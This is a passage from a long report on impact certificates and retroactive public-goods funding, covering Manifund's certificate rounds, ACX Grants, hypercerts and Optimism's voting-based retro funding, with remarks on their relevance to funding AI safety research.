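where *R* is the good it has already done, *S* is the further good it will do if it succeeds, and *p* is the chance that it succeeds. Mehta's marketplace had sold nothing, so *R* was close to zero. With *S* at $1 million, a judge who puts *p* at 5% arrives at $50,000, and a judge who puts it at 0.1% arrives at $1,000. They could agree about everything Mehta had done in the past six months and still differ by a factor of fifty. What they disagree about is *p* and *S*, which are exactly what a conventional grantmaker has to estimate before a project starts. The retro funder has six more months of evidence but is still making a prediction, and the investor has to predict that prediction.

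Alexander's original rule, to count only completed work, would have kept the judges closer to *R*. Under the instructions they received, they were to consider a part-finished project's current state "and what that suggests about its future results". Denicola complained that investors hadn't known which rule the judges would follow. Both rules have a serious drawback. Paying for prospects rewards founders who can make an unfinished project sound exciting, as one commenter warned, while Mehta would have received almost nothing if the judges had paid only for completed results, however good his idea was.

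Alexander defended the early judgment by comparing himself to someone who buys shares in a young company from its first investors, and who also pays partly for future growth. But that buyer expects to resell the shares, and the company's eventual profits will show who was right. Nobody had promised to buy certificates from Alexander, so his forecast determined what the investors earned.

Paying the median valuation made things worse for a project like this. Abramovitch could have valued it at $5,000 or $5 million and the payment would still have been $1,000. The mean of the judges' actual valuations would have been at least $10,000. A commenter calculated that nine of the 18 projects would have made a profit if each judge had bought separately, with enough money to buy everything they wanted. I would not treat those nine as successes, because the highest of five guesses is often too high.

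Alexander felt that he had failed Mehta, because certificates were meant to free funders from "having to play prophet". He offered Mehta and Saldanha the choice of taking the $1,000 valuation immediately or keeping their certificates and selling them to him once the project had gone as far as it would go. He would then pay nothing if it had failed, and up to $10,000 if it had succeeded.

Judging the project later was the right remedy, but the cap made waiting for that judgment a poor bet. Giving up a certain $1,000 for a payment of $10,000 makes sense only if the chance of that payment is above 10%. Abramovitch, the project's greatest admirer, put the chance of a million-dollar success at 5% to 10%. By his estimate, they should have taken the $1,000 unless a more modest success would also have earned a good price. Mehta's Manifund account shows a later $500 trade, which would fit a sale of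 his half at the $1,000 valuation, while Saldanha kept his certificates.

The marketplace opened in November 2024, more than a year after the judging. Mehta reports in *Retroactive Impact funding for Journalists* that 13 people had since bought $125 of certificates, two other projects had adapted the code, and a peer-reviewed conference had published a paper on the work. The sales look much closer to what the judges with low estimates expected than to a million-dollar success. But they don't prove Abramovitch wrong, because he gave the project at most a 10% chance of reaching $1 million. Testing his judgment would take many such projects and a judge willing to reassess each one years later.

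### One buyer and one sale date

Alexander gave the trial four out of ten. The market's mechanics had worked, nobody had found a loophole, and some of the projects were good. But investors were supposed to find projects that he and the other judges would value, and he and Chen disagreed with many of the investors' choices. He also thought most of the projects would have happened without the market, funded by ordinary grants.

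Chen gave it six. He calculated that, excluding the family money behind the Polymarket project, investors had spent about $26,000 to produce between $21,000 and $31,000 of value, which seemed reasonable to him. He wanted to admit investors who weren't accredited, evaluate projects more often and give founders more feedback. But he too came to think that a body that selects early projects very carefully, as the startup programme Y Combinator does, might do better than a competitive market. He also wrote that Alexander had chosen better projects in his first conventional grants round, though that round offered much more money and may have attracted stronger applicants.

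Alexander called the market "in many ways fake" because it had one buyer with a small budget and every certificate had to be sold after six months. With a single buyer, investors study that buyer's taste. Denicola's first test for a project was "Would Scott like this?" An investor who knew more than Alexander about a subject could profit from that knowledge only if Alexander came to agree. With several independent buyers, Abramovitch could have bought Mehta's certificates at his own price, and an investor could have backed a project that only one buyer was likely to want. Alexander hoped to recruit established charities as buyers for the next rounds.

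A single sale date favours projects that show results before it. One commenter argued that this might suit work on an urgent problem like covid, but that money for reducing existential risk should mostly come from much later sales. Investors could trade among themselves before September and keep their certificates afterwards, but they had little reason to keep them without another committed buyer. An AI safety researcher who needed five years to show that an idea worked would have had about as much to show at the judging as Mehta did.

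## Later certificate rounds at Manifund, 2023 to 2024

The forecasting market had one buyer, one sale date and only wealthy investors. In four more rounds, Manifund tried certificates for essays, made monthly offers, opened the market to ordinary donors and recruited five retro funders.

### Two essay contests

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered $225,000 in prizes for essays about advanced AI in its AI Worldviews Contest. Manifund invited entrants to sell their possible winnings. In an example from *Open Thread 270* (Alexander, 2023), an author who sees a 10% chance of winning the $50,000 first prize values the essay at $5,000, while an investor who sees a 20% chance values it at $10,000. If they trade at $7,500, both expect to gain.

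Such a price would have been easier to interpret than most certificate prices because the size of the prize was known in advance, so buyers didn't have to guess how much a later judge would pay. A sale at $7,500, for example, implies a 15% chance of winning. But hardly anyone sold, and only five essays became certificates. Manifund had approached the organiser too late for an official partnership, and most of the authors it contacted declined, including all the eventual winners. Manifund rated the round two out of ten and noted that the investment came after the authors had done all the work, so it couldn't have made any essay possible. Buyers also had reason to be wary, since an author who was sure of winning would rather keep the prize.

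Manifund next ran an essay contest with an official partner, ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. They offered $6,000 for essays making bold predictions about China. Manifund had expected 50 to 100 submissions, but its website lists nine essays. Certificates confused the competitors and attracted no investors. The contest was a weak test of certificates because Manifund treated it as roughly its third priority. However, the small prizes also left investors little to win, and essay writers seldom need start-up money.

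### Monthly offers and prices that ran too high

The Manifold Community Fund, which ran from November 2023 to February 2024, rewarded projects that improved Manifold. Manifund planned three monthly payments of about $10,000 each. In the end it paid $16,000 to 12 projects.

The judges made offers every month and usually wrote comments explaining them. Manifund thought the comments helped founders. Nobody accepted an offer until the final round. The judges offered *R*, the value of the work already done, while an owner who waited could expect *R* plus the value of whatever the founder did next, so selling early made no sense. The judges could have raised their offers by also paying for expected future work, but that would have brought back the disagreement over Mehta's marketplace.

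Fewer of Manifold's staff took part in the judging each month, and the final evaluation came a month late, even though they were judging small projects for a site they ran themselves. Few people can judge an AI safety paper, and reading one closely enough to price it takes longer than judging one of those projects.

In earlier rounds, hardly anyone traded certificates after the first sale, perhaps because every seller had to find a buyer. So Manifund added an automated market maker, a program that holds some cash and some shares and always quotes a price. The price rises when people buy from the program and falls when they sell to it. Trading increased, but every project became overpriced.

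Suppose the program values a project at $2,000. One trader thinks the project is worth $3,000 and buys until the valuation reaches $2,500. Another thinks it is worth $1,000. On a stock exchange she could short it by borrowing shares, selling them at the higher price and buying them back later for less, and her selling would push the price down. Manifund hadn't built a way to short. People who already owned shares could sell them, but a sceptic who owned none could only stay away, so the price reflected the optimists' beliefs without much of what the pessimists knew.

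The program also needed cash and shares to start with, which raised prices before anyone traded. For example, a founder who needs $500 and is willing to give up half the shares could sell that half for $500, which values the project at $1,000. If the program must start with $100 and a tenth of the shares, the founder has to raise $600 by selling the remaining 40%, which values the project at $1,500.

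Manifund dropped the auction, so founders had to choose one fixed sum and valuation. This was meant to be simpler, but people found it more confusing. The best projects received no money from investors at the start, and Manifund concluded that a simple prize would probably have worked just as well.

### ACX Grants 2024

The largest round grew out of ACX Grants, through which Alexander and other donors support projects proposed by readers of Astral Codex Ten. They gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects. Applicants they turned down could offer certificates to investors, and more than 50 did. Twelve of these projects raised at least the minimum they needed, about $50,000 in total at a combined valuation of about $200,000.

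Five retro funders agreed to consider buying the certificates a year later: the next round of ACX Grants, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Animal Welfare Fund and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. Together they gave away roughly $5 million to $33 million a year. But Manifund admitted that the broad criteria made it hard for investors to tell how likely a payment was or how large it would be. Alexander also warned that most of the funders had narrow interests, so a project might have only one or two possible buyers. AI safety projects had better prospects than most because the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both support such work.

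At least four of the funded projects had some connection with AI safety. According to Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*, three of them were:

- the first year of AI Safety Tokyo
- a plan to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to students in Bangalore, which Manifund liked because many people trace their interest in AI alignment to the book
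- a YouTube series with one planned episode on AI risk.

The fourth was a public online Turing Test, a game in which players try to tell a language model from a person. Chen thought it was relevant to research on AI deception.

Apart from the Turing Test, these projects mostly aimed to inform people or draw them into the field. After a year, a judge could count books or viewers but would still have to guess whether anyone would go on to do useful research, as with the Maryland course. One commenter objected that investors in some projects were predicting how grantmakers would judge those projects a year later with much the same information. An organiser replied that this depended on how much new information would emerge that year, and that he expected enough. Another commenter thought the method would suit new global health charities better, because after five years funders could compare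 them with established ones. He thought certificates for work aimed at the long-term future were less likely to solve an existing problem.

### Choosing from what grantmakers had passed over

Most of the obviously good applications had already received grants and never reached the market. The commenter who preferred global health, and who had a $500 budget from Manifund to invest, argued that Alexander had already picked the projects he expected to like, so investors could profit from him only by predicting his later opinion better than he could. The commenter doubted that they would do this often enough to break even. If an investor did, that would be some evidence that the investor was a better grantmaker than Alexander.

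Alexander's refusal to fund a project may have been a weaker sign of poor quality in AI safety, though. In *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, he said he was hesitant to fund AI safety himself because the work was hard to judge and he might have conflicts of interest, so he expected more of it to reach the market. In the same call, he said the organisers would screen out projects that risked severe harm, which he considered an especially serious danger in AI safety.

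He passed over some projects for reasons that had little to do with their merit. He thought a platform to help migrants start small businesses was a great idea but didn't feel qualified to assess it. He avoided the Bangalore book project because people had been angry when someone spent charity money on a similar one. Investors with the right expertise, or with less reputation at risk, could have made better choices in such cases.

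Selling only rejected projects also gave founders a reason to want rejection. One commenter pointed out that a founder could write a bad proposal on purpose, pay the costs privately and later collect the full value of the result. Another replied that the retro funders didn't have to buy and could refuse anyone they suspected of this.

### What success would pay

Manifund described the payment rule in two ways. According to its later account, the funders had agreed to treat a finished project as a grant application certain to succeed. Grants usually cover costs, so this seems to mean that if a funder would give $20,000 to a $20,000 project certain to succeed, it would pay $20,000 for the finished project. But the project might have had only a 50% chance of success when investors put in their money, in which case they would get back $10,000 on average, half of what they invested.

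The announcement quoted Alexander's version, in which the funder pays what it would have granted in advance, divided by the chance of success. Investors then break even on average but earn nothing extra for taking a risk or waiting a year. The last row below shows the effect a 20% premium would have had.

| Payment if a $20,000 project succeeds | Average payment at a 50% chance | Average result for investors |
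|---|---|---|
| $20,000, matching the cost | $10,000 | lose half |
| $40,000, the cost divided by the chance | $20,000 | break even |
| $48,000, the same with a 20% premium | $24,000 | gain 20% |

The commenter who had raised the missing premium with Alexander decided not to press the point. He didn't want to be too paternalistic if investors, founders and organisers all understood and were happy with the terms, and he thought it better to get this market running than to keep debating the design. But he said people learn less from an unsound design, because if it fails they can't tell whether impact markets in general don't work or only that version.

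Alexander's formula also fails for the projects that most needed investors, because it starts from the grant a funder would have made, which is zero for a rejected project. A commenter imagined a $10 project that a funder gives a 1% chance of producing $100 of value. The expected value is $1, so the funder rejects it. If an investor disagrees and pays for the project, and it succeeds, the formula doesn't give a sensible price for the funder to pay.

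A defender of the market answered that the funder should pay the full $100. If the funder's estimate is right, only one such project in a hundred will succeed, so it will pay an average of $1 per project and get $1 of value. This rule is workable, but it replaces the formula. Alexander used something similar in his example, in which investors fund a $50,000 lobbying campaign that he had expected to fail. The campaign succeeds, and a charity pays $75,000, the most it would have spent to get such a law. Investors would break even on average if the campaign had a two-thirds chance of success.

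But the defender also said that the retro funders would ultimately decide, and that each might handle such cases differently. The commenter objected that investors might reasonably expect one method and then face a less generous one. This complaint was fair, and Denicola had made a similar one about the 2023 market.

The founders' shares made it even harder for investors to profit. The 12 projects raised about $50,000 at a combined valuation of $200,000, so investors owned about a quarter of the shares overall. Suppose investors pay $10,000 for a quarter of a project that costs $10,000. If a funder that had put the chance of success at 50% later pays $20,000 for the whole certificate, the investors receive $5,000 and lose half their money even though the project succeeded. They would recover their money on a success only if the funder had put the chance at 25% or lower. They would do better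 if the funder paid for the full value of the impact, or would have granted more than the investors had put in.

Alexander said he wouldn't buy any certificate he valued at less than half its starting price, because he wanted to avoid many small claims. Investors in a partly successful project might therefore get nothing from him.

### Investing without private profit

These terms would have deterred anyone seeking a large personal profit, but US law had already ruled that out. Alexander explained that a market resembling a stock exchange would need approvals from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American investments, and that the organisers weren't equipped to get them. In 2023 they had therefore admitted only accredited investors. In 2024 Manifund followed the model of a donor-advised fund, which lets donors direct money they have already given to charity. Buying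 a certificate was a tax-deductible donation to Manifund, so anyone could take part, but the money and any profit could be used only for charitable purposes.

A donor who spends $100 on certificates and loses half of it on average has supported the same project as someone who gave $100 outright, and still has $50 to give away. Small donors also need less of a risk premium, because $200 given to charity does roughly twice as much good as $100, so they have less reason to avoid risk than most people do with their own savings. As in 2023, though, investors who are partly donating make the starting prices poor forecasts.

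Even on these terms, few investors came forward. Halfway through the round, Manifund gave 24 people $500 each to invest. Anton Makiievskyi, a donor, funded these budgets and gave one of the 24, Jason, another $5,000 after noticing his thoughtful comments. The budgets totaled $17,000, equal to about a third of what the 12 projects raised. The small investors risked none of their own money, and some strongly disliked the emphasis on profit. Most projects also needed more than $500, so several people had to back the same one before it could go ahead.

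Manifund still called the scheme a huge success, mainly because the small investors wrote detailed comments and talked to founders. Most of the 17 who answered a survey had enjoyed it. Makiievskyi spotted a talented investor within weeks by reading the investor's comments, whereas supporters of certificates had hoped that markets would reveal such people through their profits.

### No published verdict

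In May 2024 Manifund wrote that it was less excited about certificates than before and still hadn't found a use for them that "led to better funding decisions". A few months earlier it had called them its most exciting project. Few organisations had more experience with certificates or more reason to want them to work, so its view is worth taking seriously. But that view wasn't based on a measured comparison, because nobody had yet evaluated the 2024 projects. By 2026, according to *What happened to impact markets*, Manifund thought certificates weren't worth the complication at small scale.

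In 2023 Manifund sent about $2 million to projects as grants and $45,000 through certificates. Much of the grant money went through regrantors, people who each receive a budget from a donor and choose projects themselves. Technical AI safety received $1.57 million in all. In 2024 Manifund renewed the regranting programme with about $1.6 million for six AI safety experts to give away.

Manifund had planned to send project descriptions and progress reports to the retro funders at the end of 2024 so that they could make offers. When Alexander opened his next grants round in 2025, he invited people from the certificate market to request payment. He announced 42 new grants that October in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), but said he hadn't got to the certificates yet. Bettors in Manifold's prediction market *Which of the following ACX Grants Impact Certificates will be bought back* had to wait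 for all the major funds to announce their decisions. Almost every project in that market stood at 50%, probably because hardly anyone had bet. None of the five funders appears to have published a decision.

More than two and a half years after the sale, the experiment has no known result. The projects may still have succeeded, and some funders may have paid privately. But without published verdicts, nobody can tell which investors chose well or whether their choices did better than Alexander's direct grants. The delay also makes future promises less valuable. If investors see only a 60% chance that the funders will ever judge the work, the $20,000 project that pays $40,000 on success is worth $12,000 to them on average instead of $20,000.

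Alexander published a review of his direct grants, *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, in 2025. He was especially impressed by Good Ancestors, an Australian group that lobbies for AI safety and other causes. He credited it with getting the Australian government to sign an international declaration on AI safety, and thought its achievements went a substantial way towards justifying the cost of all his grants. But he worried that lobbyists might just be better than scientists at sounding successful, and he didn't count AI regulation as an end result unless it prevented a catastrophe. He had also funded a survey of attitudes to human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. The survey led to a published paper, which he liked, but he found its effect hard to measure.

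## Hypercerts as a standard record of impact claims

Manifund kept the accounts for every certificate on its own site, so a founder couldn't sell more than 100% of a project there. But the founder could still sell the same work on another site or privately promise the credit to a donor who had never heard of Manifund. Suppose two investors each believe they own all the credit for a project worth $20,000. A retro funder that pays both spends $40,000. If it pays only one, the other gets nothing. Investors who fear this will offer less for every certificate, even those from honest founders. Christiano saw the problem in 2014, and Mehta's *Piloting Journalism Impact Certificates, a new blockspace frontier* notes that he suggested recording certificates on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls.

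Hypercerts are an attempt to turn that suggestion into a common standard. David Dalrymple (davidad) introduced them at a conference in June 2022. Protocol Labs, the company behind the Filecoin storage network and the IPFS file-sharing system, then set out to build them, hoping to support at least three "impact economies" within a year. The Hypercerts Foundation (2023) published the design in a white paper in February 2023. The foundation gave safe AI as one example of a problem that needed new ways of raising money.

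### Six fields

Suppose two researchers, Ines and Omar, spend 2025 writing a paper on how to detect deception in language models. Under the 2023 design, their hypercert might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contributors | Ines, Omar |
| Scope of work | the deception paper |
| Period of work | 1 January to 31 December 2025 |
| Scope of impact | all |
| Period of impact | from 1 January 2025, with no end |
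| Rights | public display of support, retroactive payments |

The contributors are the people or organisations that claim to have done the work. The scope of work consists of tags, which the authors can combine or exclude. For example, if another team wrote the software for a paper on deception, the authors could enter "the deception paper, but not its software". If the scope field is empty, the claim covers everything the contributors did in the period.

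The two impact fields let sellers offer some effects separately. In the foundation's example, someone who protects a forest sells the effect on atmospheric carbon to one buyer and every other benefit, such as biodiversity, to another. The foundation doesn't allow sellers to exclude negative effects, but it doesn't explain which of the two buyers would own the harm.

An investor should read the rights field first, to check whether a share includes a right to retroactive payments. Without that right, the owner gets only public recognition, since the record is public and every owner can display their support.

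### Preventing double sales

The technical draft by davidad (2022), in *Hypercerts*, treats each claim as a region in a space that has one dimension for each field. Take any point *x* in that space, such as one person's work on one project on one day. If *F*(*h*) is the fraction that each owner *h* holds at that point, then

Σ *F*(*h*) = 0 or 1.

In the hypercerts system, each point in the space of possible impact claims is either unclaimed or has owners whose shares add up to 100%. A new claim can't overlap an existing one, contributors must approve any new claim to their work, and nobody can erase a claim later.

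Two claims overlap only if they overlap in every field. A claim to Omar's work in 2026 doesn't overlap with the claim to the paper, because the periods of work differ. But if he registers all his deception research from 2025 as a separate claim, it will include his part of the paper. To avoid selling that part twice, he has to enter "deception research, but not the deception paper".

This check works only if the software can detect that two descriptions refer to the same work. The foundation imagined one hypercert for "IPFS" and another, on a different blockchain, that links to the code for a version of IPFS. Since people can enter any description, the foundation planned search tools to help evaluators find likely duplicates. Those tools might help evaluators catch Omar's second claim, but they wouldn't stop him from registering it.

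Overlapping claims were common in Filecoin's first round of retroactive funding, in 2024. At least three teams claimed to have contributed to each of several pieces of code, according to Cervone's *Reflections on Filecoin's first round of RetroPGF*. These claims could all be honest, since one team may maintain the code while another has written a single change to it. Cervone hoped hypercerts would help teams describe their contributions more precisely, but expected that the average judge would still struggle with closely related claims.

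The rule against overlaps also doesn't solve the harder problem of dividing credit when different projects contribute to the same result. Suppose an AI company adopts a safer way of testing its models partly because of Ines and Omar's paper and partly because of a lobbying group's campaign. The paper and the campaign are different work by different people, so both hypercerts are valid, and each may cover all the effects of its work. If a retro funder pays both of them the full value of the company's decision, it pays twice for one result. The funder has to decide how much each contributed without help from the ledger.

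### Three donors and a later buyer

The paper costs $50,000. Ines and Omar raise the money by selling half of their hypercert to three donors, which values the whole at $100,000. They keep the other half and agree to split it into shares of 30% and 20% of the whole. Some years later, a retro funder decides the paper was worth $200,000 and buys every share.

| Owner | Share | Paid at the start | Received from the retro funder |
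|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (donor) | 25% | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Ben (donor) | 15% | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Carla (donor) | 10% | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Ines | 30% | nothing | $60,000 |
| Omar | 20% | nothing | $40,000 |

In the 2023 design, a hypercert starts as one token that represents 100% of the claim, and its owner splits off smaller tokens to give or sell. Ada could sell her 25% to another investor before the retro funder appears, unless the authors had restricted resale. After buying the shares, the retro funder can retire them by sending them to an address that nobody controls, which proves that the funder will never resell them.

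Ada could also divide her share by effect, into 25% of the paper's effects on AI companies and 25% of all its other effects. Everyone else's holdings would stay the same. A funder interested only in company practice could then buy only the first part. However, the effects of research are harder to separate than effects on carbon and biodiversity. If a company changes its tests because a regulator cited the paper, both parts seem to cover that change.

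The record can't show whether 30 to 20 was a fair division between Ines and Omar, but they can agree on their shares while they still remember who did what. Christiano and Grace had also required joint sellers to agree on their shares in advance. A funder can then look up the division ten years later, even if Ines and Omar have changed jobs or fallen out. That would be useful for safety research whose value takes years to become clear.

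### Evaluations by other people

A hypercert has no field for the size of the impact. In the foundation's example, the hypercert covers protecting 200 trees. The project reports that the trees removed five tons of carbon dioxide, while an independent auditor finds that some were unhealthy and puts the figure at four. Both can attach their evaluations to the same claim, and other evaluators can dispute them or add their own.

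This suits delayed judgment well. One reviewer might call the deception paper promising in 2026, another might report in 2029 that companies use its method, and a third might show in 2031 that newer models evade it. The retro funder could read all three before setting a price. Anyone could also set aside money in advance for one of the later reviews.

The foundation argues that retroactive funding would make evaluations more honest. After an ordinary grant, the funder and the recipient both want a favourable report. A retroactive funder that hasn't yet bought anything wants an accurate one, and has reason to pay evaluators with good reputations. The argument is sound about the buyer's motives, but the people who own shares still want a high price, and they can commission evaluations too. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, a survey by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues,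 warns that tobacco research is 90 times more likely to find no harm when tobacco companies pay for it. The survey concludes that "Hypercerts solve accounting but not evaluation bottlenecks."

The Hypercerts Foundation itself advised against retroactive funding if time won't resolve the uncertainty about a project, or if the project could do serious harm. Either condition could apply to much AI safety work.

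### What people have used them for

Gitcoin, an organisation that runs donation rounds on Ethereum, hosted the first official hypercerts in 2023. Malekar, Cervone and Brammer (2023) explain in *Hypercerts* that anyone who had given a project at least $1 could claim a share of its hypercert but couldn't sell it. The projects kept 50% and would be able to sell that part one time, when the software allowed it. The donors' shares therefore served as receipts, and donors could not profit by selling them to a later buyer.

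Two events then tried retroactive funding, paying for work that was already finished. Zuzalu, a temporary community, reported that over 235 blockchain addresses had given 21.10 ETH, Ethereum's currency, to reward volunteers. At ZuConnect, a related event, the organisers collected another 17 ETH and distributed it through hypercerts, according to the Hypercerts Foundation's *Announcements* (2025). Together, the two sums were worth roughly $70,000 at the time. However, the money went to people who had helped at the events, and neither account mentions investors who had paid for the work in advance.

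In 2024 the Hypercerts Foundation held a funding round for projects that built on hypercerts or tried them out. Its *Retrospective of the Hypercerts Ecosystem Round during GG20* reports that donors gave just over $9,000 and larger funders added $60,000. The foundation had planned for 10 to 15 projects but accepted 35, which left less money for each. A 2025 round for nature projects was smaller. GainForest's *Ecocerts Development Update* lists 29 projects, a $20,000 matching pool and $4,117 from 350 donors. Donations alone averaged about $142 per project.

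Mehta's journalism marketplace, VoiceDeck, is the clearest test of whether strangers will buy hypercerts for finished work. He started from social impact bonds, which he says have raised only about $750 million worldwide since 2010. They are expensive to set up, and he cites a study that found they need at least $20 million to be viable. He wanted people with smaller budgets to be able to inspect and buy a single result. The newsrooms he worked with had already recorded results such as the arrest of a human trafficker and the suspension of a teacher who stole from a school lunch programme. Mehta priced these results, and a test version of the site offered 27 of them.

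His prototype won $10,000, and VoiceDeck attracted $1,745 in donations, more than any other project in the foundation's 2024 round. Yet hardly anyone bought from the finished marketplace, even though the results were documented and easy to understand, and buyers could spend any amount. Many more people were willing to fund the marketplace than to buy from it, and a better record wouldn't have changed that.

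Filecoin apparently didn't need hypercerts for retroactive funding. Between early 2024 and late 2025, it distributed about 1,055,000 FIL, its own currency, to nearly 200 projects over three rounds. Gitcoin's account of the programme doesn't mention hypercerts. It says that a team at Protocol Labs adapted the method from Optimism's larger programme, and that selected community members voted on projects. In the first round, the top project received little more than twice as much as a typical one. Cervone thought this was far too even, because the projects differed enormously in the amount of work behind them. More precise claims might have shown voters who did what, but they would still have had to decide how much more the best work deserved.

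### From tokens to public records

In 2025 the developers moved hypercerts to the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. The Hypercerts Foundation's *December 2025* (2025) lists the core contributors as the foundation itself, GainForest and Ma Earth, which is building a crowdfunding site for land restoration. A hypercert is now a public data record, and the foundation's *What are Hypercerts?* specifies that it is "not a token".

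The Hypercerts Foundation's *Core Data Model* sets out the new record, whose core fields cover who did the work, what they did, when and where. The scope and period of the impact are no longer core fields. Contributors can have weights, so Ines and Omar could enter 3 and 2. Other people can still attach measurements and evaluations.

But Ada, Ben and Carla would have no shares to own. Under the system in the Hypercerts Foundation's *Funding & Value Flow*, a payment company or grant platform can instead publish a receipt for each donation. Receipts are voluntary and donors may stay anonymous, so a retro funder who wanted to repay the paper's early supporters might not be able to find them all. A receipt also doesn't entitle a donor to any of the retro funder's money.

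The foundation plans to add optional tokens, which the authors could give to early funders. Each record could have only one set of tokens, but Omar could still create a second record of the same paper and issue tokens for that. Most people have used hypercerts to document work and thank donors. The simpler design suits those uses, but for now it lacks the tradable share that an impact market needs.

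The number of hypercerts is hard to determine. The Hypercerts Foundation's home page for the project, *Collective Intelligence for Funding Impact*, gave no total in May 2026, and the foundation doesn't appear to have published a count of retroactive purchases. The known examples are the payments at Zuzalu and ZuConnect, and VoiceDeck's few sales. No retro funder is known to have bought a hypercert from an investor who had paid for the work at the start.

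No one appears to have used a hypercert to fund AI safety work. In 2024 the Hypercerts Foundation listed "AI safety contributions" among the uses it wanted to support, but none of the 35 projects in that year's round was clearly about AI safety. The Hypercerts home page in 2026 features land restoration and a simulation of collective decision-making. Safety researchers could still use the format to record who contributed to a paper and who paid for it, but they have little reason to until a funder promises to consult those records when deciding whom to reward.

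## Optimism's retroactive funding of software

Filecoin took its method from a much larger programme at Optimism, a network that processes transactions cheaply and records them on Ethereum. Optimism paid out $1 million in its first round in 2021, and by June 2025 it had committed about 76 million OP, its own token, to later rounds. OP holders can vote on how the network develops, but a separate chamber, the Citizens' House, decided who received the retroactive payments. Its members, called badgeholders, each had one vote regardless of how many tokens they owned.

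The original plan included investors. In July 2021 Jinglan Wang and colleagues, working with Buterin, proposed a retro funder called the "results oracle". According to Matuschak's *Retroactive public goods funding*, a project would raise early money by giving tokens to its first contributors, and the oracle would later offer to buy those tokens. The tokens would therefore work much like shares in an impact certificate. An EA Forum summary adds that other funders could reward the project by buying its tokens too.

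Optimism built an oracle to judge finished work and paid projects directly, without a market for investors. No outside investor is known to have funded a project in return for a share of its payment. Buterin's review of the first round mentioned such investors only as a hypothetical, and dwddao and colleagues still called impact markets a "vision" after four rounds. Developers had to live on savings, grants or other income until they were paid. The programme therefore provides evidence about how well people judge finished work and whether the prospect of payment changes behaviour, but not about whether investors can pick successful projects.

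### Voting on projects

| Round | Voting or measurement period | Money available | Projects | What voters decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 2021 | $1 million | 58 funded | votes for each project |
| 2 | early 2023 | 10 million OP | about 200 | a sum for each project |
| 3 | late 2023 | 30 million OP | over 600 | a sum for each project |
| 4 | June to July 2024 | 10 million OP | about 200 | how much each of 16 metrics should count |
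| 5 | late 2024 | 8 million OP | 20 to 30 per category | a sum for each project in one category |
| Season 7 | February to July 2025 | up to 16 million OP | over 300 applicants | which scoring formula to use |

Optimism also ran a smaller sixth round for work on its own governance.

In the first round, 22 badgeholders used quadratic voting, in which casting *n* votes for a project costs *n*² credits. A voter with 100 credits could give one project ten votes or four projects five votes each. In *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1*, Buterin (2021) thought the winners were somewhat better than those of a comparable Gitcoin donation round. He thought this might be because the badgeholders knew more than Gitcoin's donors or because finished work is easier to judge, but a single comparison can't separate these explanations.

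The top project received exactly three times as much as the one in 25th place, a spread Buterin considered too even. He blamed the formula, which paid projects in proportion to their votes. Gitcoin's formula squares the equivalent total, which would have turned the three-to-one gap into nine to one. So the formula for converting votes into money could matter as much as the voters' opinions.

All the major winners were technology projects, although the rules didn't require this. Buterin gave ethereum.cn, a site that translates technical articles into Chinese, as an example of what voters might have missed. To judge it, a voter would need to read Chinese, know the local community and understand what non-technical readers find useful, and he thought basically none of the 22 voters could do all three. Optimism could recruit specialists in every area, but then only one to five of them would understand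 any given project, and everyone else would still be voting on it. A panel that covered all of AI safety would have the same problem with most papers.

The badgeholders also debated whether to favour projects that had no other income. Buterin imagined a young developer with a 50% chance of a retroactive payment and a 30% chance of finding success some other way. If the two are independent, the developer has a 35% chance of ending up with neither. If voters pay only people who haven't succeeded elsewhere, the chance falls to 20%, which makes the work much less frightening. An investor with small stakes in many projects wouldn't care, because the average payment is the same. Buterin supported a slight preference for projects without other income, since checking who needs money takes effort and encourages people to hide what they have. Optimism had no investors to carry the risk for developers,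 so they had to carry it themselves.

### Too many projects and too little agreement

The second and third rounds were far bigger. Open Source Observer, a data group that Cervone co-founded, helped Optimism measure projects from the second round onwards. According to Open Source Observer's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, badgeholders in the second round had to decide how much to give each of 200 projects with very few tools, and resorted to sharing spreadsheets. *Making Optimism Retro Funding Strategyproof* counts 643 applications and 145 ballots in the third round. Projects supplied their own figures, which voters couldn't compare. A project needed 17 votes to receive anything, so projects near that threshold campaigned for votes. Voters struggled to distinguish weak projects from good ones that few people had heard of.

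Optimism also switched from using the mean of the votes in the second round to using versions of the median in the third. Suppose five voters would give a project 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 14% of the money. The mean is 4% and the median is 2%. If the last voter is a friend of the project and raises their vote from 14% to 24%, the mean rises to 6% and the median stays at 2%. But the median also stays at 2% if the last voter is the only one who understands the project, much as Abramovitch's high valuation had no effect on Mehta's payment in 2023. Dwddao and colleagues report that under median voting the top 1% of projects received only six times as much as a typical one.

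*A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025) recommends a voting rule called moving phantoms to resist manipulation while still using up the budget. The rule adds artificial votes to the real ones for each project, takes the median, and shifts the artificial votes until the medians add up to the money available. This can remove a voter's reason to exaggerate, but an honest voter who doesn't understand a project will still vote badly.

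For the fifth round, Optimism divided voters by expertise and gave each group a single category of 20 to 30 projects. Experts and non-experts chose different projects and spread the money differently. After seeing both results, about 80% of the voters who answered a survey preferred the experts' choices. This is one of the programme's more useful findings for AI safety, where most donors are not researchers. One participant objected that Optimism had discouraged the two groups from talking to each other, so the experiment couldn't show how well non-experts would have done with expert advice. The objection is fair, and a funder could easily test it.

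Even so, funding was spread very evenly, and voters felt that the best projects had received too little. Cervone, writing from memory, explained that many voters gave 1% or 2% to every project that had done some good and hesitated to give any project more than 10%. A small project might get a median of 1% to 2%, and a large one 3% to 5%. A large team could therefore earn more by splitting its work into five small projects, which would get 5% to 10% in total. Researchers could do the same by splitting a result across several papers.

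Open Source Observer concluded that people are good at judging which of two projects is more valuable but bad at judging how much more valuable it is. Retroactive funding depends on the second skill, because funders have to decide how much to pay each project. A safety funder could set a payment for each rank beforehand and ask judges only to rank the projects, although investors would then be betting on a project's rank rather than its value.

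### Scoring projects by formula

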